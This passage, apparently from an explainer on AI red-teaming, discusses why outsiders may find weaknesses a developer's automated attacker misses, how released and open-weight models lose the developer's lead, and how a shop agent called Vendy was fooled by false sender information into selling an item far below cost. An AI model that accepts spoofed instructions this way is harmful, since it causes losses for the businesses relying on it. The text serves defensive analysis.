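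Real searches aren't independent, so the formula can overstate or understate the risk. If outsiders mostly find the same weaknesses as the developer, as happened with the fake chain of thought, the developer will already have fixed most of them and the risk is lower than the formula gives. If they search where the developer's attacker is weak, the risk is higher. GPT-Red has trained less on images and long conversations, so OpenAI would have much less of a lead over an outsider who specialised in those. This is a reason for developers to keep using human red-teamers and attackers built by other organisations, even if each finds fewer weaknesses than their own model does.

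The developer's advantages also shrink once the model is in use. A released version stays fixed until the developer replaces it, while outsiders can switch to each better open model as it appears. If the developer releases the weights, outsiders can also access the model's internals, practise attacks on it without limit, and keep using an old version after a better one comes out.

Products that other companies build on a developer's model are even harder to protect. The developer may not know which tools the product's agent can use, what data it can read or whose messages it trusts. The company that built the product knows these things, but it usually can't see the model's hidden reasoning, retrain the model or afford a large attacker of its own. An outsider only needs to find a flaw in how the model and the product fit together. Vendy, for example, accepted false information about who had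 sent a message.

The builder of a product can still limit the damage with ordinary software that no prompt can change. Vendy had such a rule, a minimum price of $0.50, but it did little to protect an item worth more than $100. A minimum based on each item's cost would have prevented most of the loss even after the model had been fooled.
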